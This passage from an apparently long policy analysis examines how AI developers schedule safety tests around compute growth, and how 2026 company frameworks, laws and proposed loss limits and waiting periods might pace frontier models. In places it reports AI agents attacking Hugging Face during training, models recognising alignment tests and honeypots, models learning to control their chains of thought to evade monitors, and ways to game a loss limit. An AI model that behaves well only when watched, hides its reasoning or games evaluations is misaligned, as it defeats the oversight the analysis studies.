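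In the example at the start of the report, a developer doubles its raw compute and uses a new method worth 8x, which increases effective compute by 16x. Suppose it follows Anthropic's 2023 rule and its last model barely avoided setting off the alarm. The danger level is then 6x away. The new run reaches the 4x trigger twice, at 4x and at 16x, and passes the danger level in between. A developer that tests only finished models would discover this only at 16x, when the model has about 2.7 times the effective compute of the danger level.

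Anthropic's rule covered this case by requiring tests during training. If the 8x gain holds throughout, effective compute reaches 4x when the run is a quarter done and 6x when it is three-eighths done. Testing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) at the quarter mark would trigger the warning in time.

To schedule that test, however, the developer must already know that the gain is 8x. The table shows what happens if it expects less.

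| Gain the developer expects | When the first test falls due | Actual effective compute at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 8x (correct) | 25% of the way through | 4x |
| 6x | 33% | 5.3x |
| 4x | 50% | 8x |
| 2x | At the end | 16x |
| None | No test due | 16x when the run ends |

The buffer covers an underestimate of up to 1.5x. On Davidson's illustrative numbers, a trial at 1% of full size would understate the gain by 1.7x. If the gain grew with scale as steeply as the Transformer's lead over the LSTM, the trial would understate it by 6x. With either error, the model could pass the danger level before its first test.

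A 13-week run at a steady speed goes from 4x to 6x in about 11 days. A thorough round of safety tests can easily take longer, so the developer would have to pause the run to wait for results. Without the breakthrough, the same run would have ended at 2x and needed no test.

The developer's own researchers estimate the gain. None of the three frameworks prescribed a method or called for an outside check. OpenAI's recent proposal to limit pretraining loss would make this estimate unnecessary, at least for pretraining, because a company can measure loss directly.

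Even without such a limit, a developer can detect a bad estimate early by tracking loss. With an 8x gain, the new model would match the previous model's final loss after about one-sixteenth of the run, or six days. A developer expecting a 2x gain would not expect this for more than three weeks. The match would probably come somewhat later than six days, because a large, half-trained network usually does worse than a smaller one that has finished training on the same compute, but it would still be early. Checking for it would take almost no extra work. The developer could therefore discover an unexpected pretraining breakthrough before the run ends, provided somebody compares the actual and expected loss curves and has the authority to stop.

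### What tests during training can miss

Checkpoint tests work best for abilities that grow steadily during training and that the developer already knows how to measure. AISI's simulated network attack tests are a good example because they give credit for each completed step.

Tests of an unfinished base model work less well for abilities that post-training will draw out later. The model can't yet follow instructions reliably or use tools, so testers must put a copy through at least a short version of post-training to find out what it could do. If advanced mathematics had been the dangerous ability, a test of DeepSeek's V3 base model would not have detected it, even though reinforcement learning then made the model about five times as accurate on competition problems. A trigger based on raw compute would also have missed the change, because reinforcement learning added only about 4% to the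 compute used.

A developer can also pause reinforcement learning every few hundred rounds to test a checkpoint. The tests would need to measure ability instead of pretraining loss, and let the model think for as long as later users might allow.

Testers also have to draw out a model's full abilities. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. But such omissions matter for the arithmetic above, because a threefold gain from better prompting, if a test missed it, would be twice the 1.5x margin.

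A checkpoint test comes after the training that produced the checkpoint, so it is too late if the model can do damage while it trains, for instance because it can run code on machines with an internet connection. OpenAI added continuous monitoring for this reason after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), software now inspects each token the model produces and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run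 them.

This kind of monitoring is a useful complement to tests because it doesn't require an estimate of the algorithmic gain. However, the monitors must be able to recognise bad behaviour by a model stronger than the ones they were built for.

### How large a buffer would have to be

Anthropic's 6x buffer had to cover both the interval between tests and the improvements that developers or users could make to a model after it had passed, through better prompting or tools.

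When the companies wrote their first frameworks, the best evidence on the size of these gains was work that Tom Davidson presented in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. It put many of the gains above 5x and some above 20x. Davidson and three co-authors published the work that December as *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which sorts the improvements into five kinds: tool use, better prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating data for further training.

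Suppose a model narrowly passes its tests, the developer raises effective compute by 4x before testing again, and somebody meanwhile finds a 5x improvement of this kind. The total increase is 4 × 5 = 20x, far beyond a 6x buffer. A 20x improvement would make it 80x. Effective compute grows about 10x a year from raw compute and pretraining methods combined, so a 20x buffer would set off the alarm about 16 months before models gained the dangerous ability, and an 80x buffer nearly two years before. The company would spend most of that time paying for safeguards against an ability its models didn't have, and it would be under constant pressure to set the alarm later.

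Davidson and his co-authors ran no experiments and took these figures from published results, mostly on models much weaker than today's. Each gain applied to particular tasks, so it would be wrong to multiply them together for every danger. Current models are also already trained to reason at length and use tools, so some of what was then an improvement after training is now part of the model that a company tests. But reasoning models confirmed the general point that such gains can be large, since Epoch AI estimated the gain from reasoning training at around 10x.

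A better test can reduce the size of the safety buffer a company needs. If the tester applies every known improvement, the buffer has to cover only improvements discovered before the next round of testing.

Anthropic's 2024 review suggests that the 6x figure was never very solid. The company admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough guesses. It considered this acceptable while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. It had also finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.

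Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records these changes. In October 2024 the company kept the 4x trigger but extended the calendar interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had forced staff to rush tests instead of improving them. It also replaced the 6x buffer with a general duty to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. That is a fair description of the science, but Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer around the time OpenAI's first reasoning models showed how much a small amount of extra training could improve a model.

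### The rules at the end of 2026

All three companies have moved away from fixed triggers. Google DeepMind dropped its 6x figure in February 2025. Its revised framework uses an alert threshold, which should flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next tests. The framework also allows more frequent tests if progress speeds up. A September 2025 version extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

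OpenAI removed the 2x figure and the breakthrough trigger in April 2025. After that, its rules covered frontier models intended for release, agents that substantially advanced the frontier even if only staff used them, and unexpectedly capable updates. Models at the High level needed safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also needed them during development. Because of this development requirement, the August 2026 evidence about Astra immediately affected research inside the company, although OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes that evidence as preliminary.

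That month OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the text dated from 2023, and that OpenAI was adopting tougher safeguards for scaling up post-training. While its largest reinforcement-learning run was on hold, the company trained and tested smaller models for evidence of how the large one would behave. This applies staged scaling to post-training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. During research, the main protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment the model should be unable to leave.

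Anthropic dropped the 4x trigger when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company also dropped its promise to stop training if it couldn't make a model safe enough. One executive said unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic still says it would delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no rival was close behind, and that it remains free to pause in other cases.

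The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its requirements attach to publication and use, and none of them falls due at a set point in training:

- Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Internal models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research always count.
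- If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks.
- If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of those kinds, it has 30 days from that decision to publish an analysis.

The 16x run would have required two rounds of tests under the 2023 policy, one of them in the middle of training. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could finish the run and give the model to its staff. It would have to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that the risk had risen significantly, however long it took to reach that conclusion.

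In practice Anthropic does more than this. It held a 24-hour review before staff began to use Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review process before internal deployment. The report also lists as a limitation that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". But a company can change a practice more easily than a published rule, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has followed the practice.

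Fixed reporting dates also don't adjust to the speed of progress. The policy has a threshold for a doubling of that speed, which it illustrates with effective compute. If effective compute normally grows 9x a year, 3x from more compute and 3x from better methods, then doubling the rate means 81x a year. A developer passes a fourfold trigger about every seven and a half months at 9x a year and about every four months at 81x, so the old rule would automatically have doubled the frequency of the tests. If a company reports every six months, its effective compute grows 3x between reports at the normal rate. At the doubled rate it grows 9x, which is more than the old 6x buffer.

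### A threshold met in advance

In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had by then already crossed the threshold for a doubled rate of progress. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

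On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the declaration in an amended prospectus for the company's planned share sale, but found no separate announcement. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, which it did not think had met the threshold.

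The two statements are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it either observes or expects. Acting on expectation is sensible because benchmark scores can show a speedup in research only after the faster research has produced a model, and Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it missed an acceleration until afterwards. But Zinner points out that outsiders can't check a forecast. Anthropic has not named the future models it is considering or published how much faster it expects them to make progress, and METR had to leave forecasts for future models out of its public assessment.

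It is less clear what the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and have AI systems search them for problems, run systematic alignment tests, and have at least one outside expert review its Risk Reports. The stricter measures in the same table, such as a strong argument that even a malicious insider could not cause a catastrophe, are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to them alone. One of its firm rules requires a full external review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold. It is open to interpretation whether that rule applies when the threshold has been met but no existing model has crossed it.

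Later in November, Anthropic brought back something like OpenAI's old breakthrough trigger. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company now assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. An ninh Thủ đô's *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới* reports that it will wait two weeks after finishing a model before using it to help train the next.

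Monitorability is separate from the size of the gain. A method that made a model reason in lists of numbers, as Sable does, might add little ability and still fail the assessment because staff could no longer read the model's reasoning, while an easily monitored method might pass and then turn out to give an 8x gain. An assessment that covered both, with trials at several sizes, would guard against a sudden jump better than any of the 2023 triggers because it would come before the large run. But the word "significant", like "major" in OpenAI's rule, still leaves the company to decide which advances qualify.

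### Models that recognise tests

All of these rules rely on models behaving in tests much as they would elsewhere. In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor published a study for METR, *Measuring alignment eval tells* (summarised in METR's *Notes*), that casts doubt on whether they do. The researchers had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves well, and 36 capability tests, which examine what it can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often noticed that an environment looked fake, or that a task was a honeypot, meaning a planted temptation to misbehave.

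Capability tests resemble exams or ordinary work, so they contain fewer clues that they are tests. An alignment test has to give the model a chance to do something wrong without letting it do real harm, so it can easily look staged. A model that recognises the test might behave well only because it knows someone is watching. The study measured whether models recognise tests, not whether they then act differently, but recognition still removes one reason for trusting a good result.

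More compute makes a model better at noticing tests as well as at everything else, so a large jump may produce both a more dangerous model and less reliable evidence about it. A developer can't solve this with a bigger buffer in effective compute, because the buffer depends on test results that reflect the model's real behaviour. Testing several checkpoints helps a little. If misbehaviour falls sharply between two checkpoints just as the model begins to remark that a task looks artificial, the testers have reason to doubt the improvement.

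That check requires that testers can read the model's reasoning. Earlier in 2026, METR fine-tuned four reasoning models on small sets of instructions about what to write in their chains of thought. On unfamiliar tasks, the models' average ability to control their chains of thought rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. This is still low, which is good for monitoring, but the models needed very little training to triple it.

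### Legal thresholds in raw compute

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. However, these laws decide which models to cover mainly by raw compute, not by the frameworks' idea of effective compute. Regulators can verify raw compute more easily.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above that threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also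 uses 10^26 FLOP.

As methods improve, models trained under a fixed compute threshold can become more capable. European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If methods have improved by 3x a year since then, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 is equivalent to one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP using 2023 methods. If the rate is 10x a year, Ho's best guess with post-training included, it is equivalent to one trained with 10^28 FLOP. A model just under the threshold can therefore be far more capable than any the negotiators had in mind.

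DeepSeek's R1 shows how large the gap between training compute and capability can be. Its base model, V3, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding 5% for the reasoning stage leaves R1 at about a third of the European threshold, although it scored within three points of o1 on Epoch AI's index. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are likewise under California's threshold. The Indian Express reports that METR found faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a rule based only on compute would not have been triggered by it.

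The laws partly address this. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold. Under the Act, compute used to generate a model's training data also counts towards its total, which matters when a company trains a small model on the output of a large one. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions.

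### Longer thinking

Training compute also doesn't measure how long a model thinks when someone uses it. Toby Ord has argued that this could undermine compute thresholds, because a developer could stay under the limit and make up the difference by having the model think longer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this argument on published benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, as part of a fellowship at MIRI. MIRI has proposed an international agreement with much lower limits than those in the laws. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and oversight above 10^22, and separately ban post-training above 10^23.

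He compared how many tokens models with different amounts of training compute needed to reach the same score. To get 70% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, models in the higher band of training compute needed about 111,000 tokens, and models with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million. He estimates that models generally need about 25x more thinking to make up for 10x less training, although the GPQA figures work out at about 14x. Both are within the 10x to 100x range that earlier researchers had estimated.

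A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 on some tasks by thinking 14 to 25 times as long. That would be expensive for a company serving millions of people but cheap for someone who needs one good answer to a dangerous question.

Extra thinking can only partly substitute for training compute, and Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds are still useful. Scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every period he examined, and models with more training compute did better at any given amount of thinking. He also compared two models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher throughout. It gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on an easier test of customer-service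 tasks. If dangerous tasks resemble the hard tests, extra thinking won't let a small model match a large one.

His evidence is weaker on what happens over time. The number of tokens models can use before their scores level off has generally grown, and the cost of running one broad set of benchmarks has fallen by about 73x a year. Cheaper thinking also makes it cheaper to produce reasoning examples for training the next model, but he could not tell from public data whether companies do this on a large scale. The comparison between bands is also rough, because newer models differ from older ones in much more than training compute.

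MIRI's separate limit on post-training at least covers the stage that the first reasoning models exploited. If DeepSeek's chips did as much work per hour in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, R1-Zero's training took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the proposed limit. A developer with a more efficient method could get the same result while staying under the limit.

Laws can also attach duties to events instead of quantities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes risk assessment the first of its five principles for legislation. Under this proposal, as Mathur describes it, companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before they began training it or using it internally, and regulators could block either step. A better algorithm can take a developer past a fourfold trigger without anyone noticing, but not past the start of a training run. However, a pre-training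 assessment would again rest on the developer's forecast of how capable the model would be.

Existing commitments are weakest on internal use. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for legal requirements such as SB 53. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the state may be unable to enforce a promise that a company leaves out of its compliance document.

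## Proposed limits on pretraining loss and waiting periods between models

Rules based on raw compute miss algorithmic improvements, and the early company frameworks that tried to count them relied on each developer's own estimate. To get around these problems, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 to limit pretraining loss, which developers can measure during training. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that developers wait before using a new model to build the next one.

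### A shared limit on loss

In his essay for OpenAI, Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on a limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and on a concrete safety milestone they must reach before going past it. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects today's alignment audits to work less well as base models improve and get better at noticing tests. He also expects the next transformative abilities to appear in models with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and wants companies to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone first uses one.

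PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. His forecast suggests stopping somewhere above 0.70, but he does not say so.

A loss limit is most clearly useful for the developer who doubles raw compute and unknowingly uses a method worth 8x. Under a fourfold trigger, that developer might not test until the run was over. Under a loss limit, it doesn't need to know the gain. It measures the loss on held-out text every few days and stops when the loss reaches the limit, so a better pretraining method only makes it stop sooner.

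Pachocki lists four weaknesses, all discussed above: laboratories' figures are hard to compare, loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Successive limits are hard to space because the loss floor is unknown. If we convert loss into compute as we did for OpenAI's 2026 models, lowering the limit from 0.76 to 0.70 would allow a 2.4x step in compute if the floor is zero, 7x if it is 0.4, and almost 160x if it is 0.6. With a floor of 0.6, the same reduction from 0.90 to 0.84 would have allowed only 11x. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow larger and larger steps, and the industry would have to narrow the spacing without knowing by how much.

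In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen, Lifland and Westover are less worried about this. They say the unknown floor and the lack of a link to real tasks matter mainly for deciding when to apply a limit, and they think one should apply now because safety methods, security and society are all unprepared. Their argument addresses when to set the first limit, but not how to space later ones.

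### Comparing laboratories

Microsoft soon published a comparable figure for its base model, MAI-2, using OpenAI's test text with permission. Mustafa Suleyman committed Microsoft to reporting its pretraining progress on a common test set. But in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's text a special case and said that comparing other laboratories would need different test text.

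Larsen and his co-authors think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. It would also be better for a third party to keep the text, since held-out text is useful only as long as nobody trains on it.

Mowshowitz argued that companies' loss figures don't have to be comparable at first, because how loss changes within one family of models is already informative. He called on Anthropic to publish its own loss curve, though he expected securities law to prevent this until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ended. Kaplan published the curve on 4 December. Hindustan Times doubts that Anthropic, now a listed company, and the developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) will accept a limit.

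### Kaplan's objections

Alongside the curve, Kaplan explained why he thinks loss is an excellent research tool but, on its own, a poor basis for a limit. His first reason, which Pachocki had conceded, was that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. For example, a limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876, but allowed the more capable o3, which had a loss of 0.902.

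Kaplan also argues that companies could easily get around a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he says a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker. A company under a limit would want its loss to look high, which is much easier to arrange than the low loss companies normally want.

Larsen and his co-authors give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a developer could raise the loss by a smaller, less obvious amount. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a million to tokens that make up 1% of the test text. Each of those tokens now has a loss of 13.8. If the model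 used to predict them about as well as the rest, its average loss rises by 0.01 × (13.8 − 0.7), or 0.13, to 0.83. A little further training could probably undo the change.

Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by fine-tuning the model to recover abilities the company had suppressed. Larsen and colleagues think that egregious cheating would usually come to light and that the industry could amend the standard as it went. They are less sure about changes that could be genuine research decisions, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once, changing its tokenizer, or adding data that happens to raise the loss.

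Kaplan also objects that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

IT之家 reports some evidence against limiting pretraining loss. Anthropic's automated misalignment score, where lower is better, falls as its base models get larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger base models do behave better, a loss limit would lose some of that benefit. But the comparison covers only four models, which may differ in more than size, and Kaplan warns that better models are also better at recognising a test.

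Kaplan partly agrees with Pachocki about monitoring. A stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when told to. Kaplan thinks companies can still catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, if they strengthen their independent monitors in proportion to their models.

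He would therefore combine loss with several other measures: benchmark scores after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, outside auditors based inside the company, and a delay before a new model helps to develop its successor. The combination would have caught o1 and o3, which a loss limit alone would have missed. It would also bring back two problems: benchmarks run out of hard questions just when a model's abilities jump, and estimates of research speed depend heavily on surveys and judgement. Loss can't replace the other measures, but it is the only one that a developer can check continuously during pretraining.

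### How much a loss limit would slow progress

If companies kept improving their models after pretraining, a limit on pretraining loss would slow them down without stopping them. Vladimir Ivanov estimated the size of this slowdown in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), using open-weight models because anyone can run their base models and measure the loss directly.

His sample is 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all of it newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a linear formula:

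ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The number c is how many points a model gains per year of later release if its base model is no better at predicting text. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight reasoning models gained overall. He concludes that if the same holds for the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress, though the interval for the remaining speed runs from 35% to 75%.

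The formula explains about 90% of the variation in scores. Using a different kind of text barely changed the result, which weakens Toby Ord's objection that OpenAI's use of code makes recent models look better. Restricting the sample to one laboratory's models changed the estimate more, but it stayed within the error bars.

Ivanov says it is far from certain that the result transfers to the leading companies, especially once a limit leaves post-training and longer thinking as the only ways to improve. He describes halving as the most a limit could achieve, with good reason, since companies would move chips and researchers from pretraining to post-training, which should then improve faster than it did in his sample.

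Progress might also slow by more than half. Ord's data covers the period when reinforcement learning was growing from a small base, and he expects the easy gains from that growth to run out. Developers of open-weight models can also train on the output of stronger closed models, which the leading companies under a limit could not do. So 52% is a reasonable central guess, but I would not treat it as an upper or lower bound.

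Ivanov cites an Epoch AI trend of 16.6 points a year for the leading models. At 52% of that speed, they would gain about 4.3 points between six-monthly tests instead of 8.3. But the gains may not come evenly. OpenAI's models gained 15.5 points on Anthropic's index in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1 with almost no change in loss, so a loss limit would not have interrupted that gain.

### Anthropic's delay and the waiting periods

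On 30 November, Amodei published proposals based on timing instead. He still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wants to slow it down, and he announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January. Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the pace METR measured, about 29 AECI points a year, six weeks of progress amounts to a little over 3 points.

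UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Anthropic has meanwhile moved dozens of engineers from improving abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other staff. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make the models harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei admits that they will make up for some of the delay.

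For the first 14 days after each model finishes training, Anthropic will also limit its staff to using the model for safety and security work, not for research that makes models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer initial wait, about 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model can help improve its successors. A regulator could extend the wait considerably, and there would be limited exceptions for safety work. Amodei compares the mechanism to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

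A waiting period delays research more when AI contributes more to it. In October, Anthropic's staff believed that their newest internal model made them twice as productive as an earlier one had. If overall progress grows as the 0.19 power of productivity, as Anthropic's April estimates imply, research without the new model runs at about 88% of its speed with the model. A 14-day wait would then delay progress by less than two days, and a 90-day wait by about 11 days. If AI systems did all the research and progress were proportional to their productivity, the 90-day wait would delay progress by 45 days. The rule would therefore slow research only slightly today but much more as AI took over the work, which is the situation Amodei most wants to slow down.

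The wait also gives testers more time. Claude Mythos Preview had a 24-hour review before staff began to use it widely, and Anthropic found some faults in its safety process only afterwards. A 14-day wait would be a clear improvement, but it would not protect against harm during the tests themselves, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

A waiting period doesn't limit the size of the next step, however. A company could wait 90 days and then start a run that amounts to a 16x step. Amodei's fifth principle for legislation considers two ways to address this. The law could limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable, or it could forbid them to train and deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second approach and would let a regulator set the levels, but the regulator would then depend on the same capability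 tests as the companies.

### OpenAI's ceiling and the problem of checking

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman published a proposal for a flexible ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to UA.News, companies would move up through a series of levels, but only after showing that they had reliable protection against the risks of the next level. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI would track the levels mainly by loss, which it calls the closest thing to an IQ score for models, and would publish its figures regularly.

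The statement doesn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Competitors who agree to slow down might also be forming an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. Amodei's proposals avoid this problem by putting the limits in legislation, which Congress would have to pass.

Until it does, outsiders have to take most of Anthropic's pause on trust. Pretraining happens inside a company's data centres, and only the company knows when it had planned to start. Outsiders can't tell a deliberate delay from November to January from an ordinary one, such as one caused by late chips. Since smaller projects continue, someone also has to decide when an experiment becomes the start of the next model. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its earlier call to pace the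 frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines."

Independent evaluators working inside the company could check the schedules, chip use and training logs. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. In his review of the new essay, Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but says that neither company has fully kept it, because both have intellectual property to protect. He also worries that a company legally required to publish risk assessments could write one document for the regulator and base its real decisions on another. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic but could publish little of its best evidence, which gives some support to the worry about access.

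### Does a pause build overhang?

Perhaps the most serious objection to all these measures is that chips and ideas keep accumulating during a pause and the company then uses them all at once, so the pause causes the large jump it was supposed to prevent.

The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. The table assumes that the compute available for the largest run keeps growing 4.5x a year. It also assumes that methods improve either 3x a year, which is the average for pretraining, or 10x a year, which is Ho's best guess when post-training is included.

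| Length of pause | Backlog if methods improve 3x a year | Backlog if methods improve 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| 90 days | 1.9x | 2.6x |
| One year | 14x | 45x |
| Two years | 180x | 2,000x |

The backlog passes 4x, Anthropic's old threshold for testing, after about four to six months. Anthropic's six-week delay and a 90-day wait are both well short of that. These backlog estimates are also too high for most real pauses, because a company would put some of the new methods into smaller models and learn less without large runs to study. The objection is therefore weak against the waiting periods now proposed and much stronger against a pause of a year or longer.

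Larsen and colleagues accept that a loss limit would build up a significant overhang of unused methods. Those methods could also leak or be stolen, which would speed up competitors that had never paused. They add that nearly every way of slowing down creates some overhang. A company that moves chips from capability research to safety research can move them back, and one that delays a release has a stronger model waiting in-house. OpenAI's proposal would create somewhat less overhang than a complete freeze, because post-training could continue.

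They still support a loss limit because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare. They think the delay does harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs that extra time. The limits might also last, or the industry might relax them gradually, and then no company would release the whole backlog at once.

A loss limit has an advantage over a waiting period because it can be relaxed gradually. Suppose a company has saved up methods worth 45x and the industry lowers the limit from 0.76 to 0.74. The company can use all its new methods but still has to stop at 0.74, so the backlog makes the run cheaper without making the model much stronger. A waiting period doesn't restrict the next run once it ends. The loss limit protects against a large jump only while companies obey it, and it doesn't cover post-training methods.

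A loss limit also becomes easier to reach over time. If methods improve 3x a year, training a model to the limit takes a third as much compute after one year and a ninth after two. More companies can then reach the limit, and each of them has to be willing to stop there.

### Limits on algorithmic research

One way to keep the backlog small is to slow the discovery of new methods, but limiting chips would do this only partly. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, studied 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3 and estimated how much compute went into developing each one. Half of them would still have been possible under strict caps, such as eight H100 chips or the total compute used to train GPT-2.

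That count gives a minor refinement the same weight as a major discovery, so it doesn't show that half of the progress would have survived. Some major discoveries took little compute, though. Vaswani and his colleagues trained their largest Transformer in three and a half days on eight chips much weaker than the H100. But the Chinchilla correction took more than 400 trial models, which would have far exceeded such caps.

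Caps on experiments could make a later jump harder to foresee. GPT-2's training used roughly 10^21 FLOP, and a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP is 100,000 times larger. If researchers had tried a method only at the smaller size, they would underestimate its gain at the larger size by 3.6x on Davidson's illustrative numbers, and by 87x if the gain grew as steeply with scale as the Transformer's lead over the LSTM. If the caps ended suddenly, companies would have a stock of promising methods and very poor estimates of how well those methods would work at full size.

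This is why some people want to restrict the research itself. Larsen and his co-authors would be much more in favour of OpenAI's proposal if it limited progress in pretraining methods as well as pretraining runs, and they have published a plan for doing so. MIRI's proposed international agreement would also restrict both compute and research.

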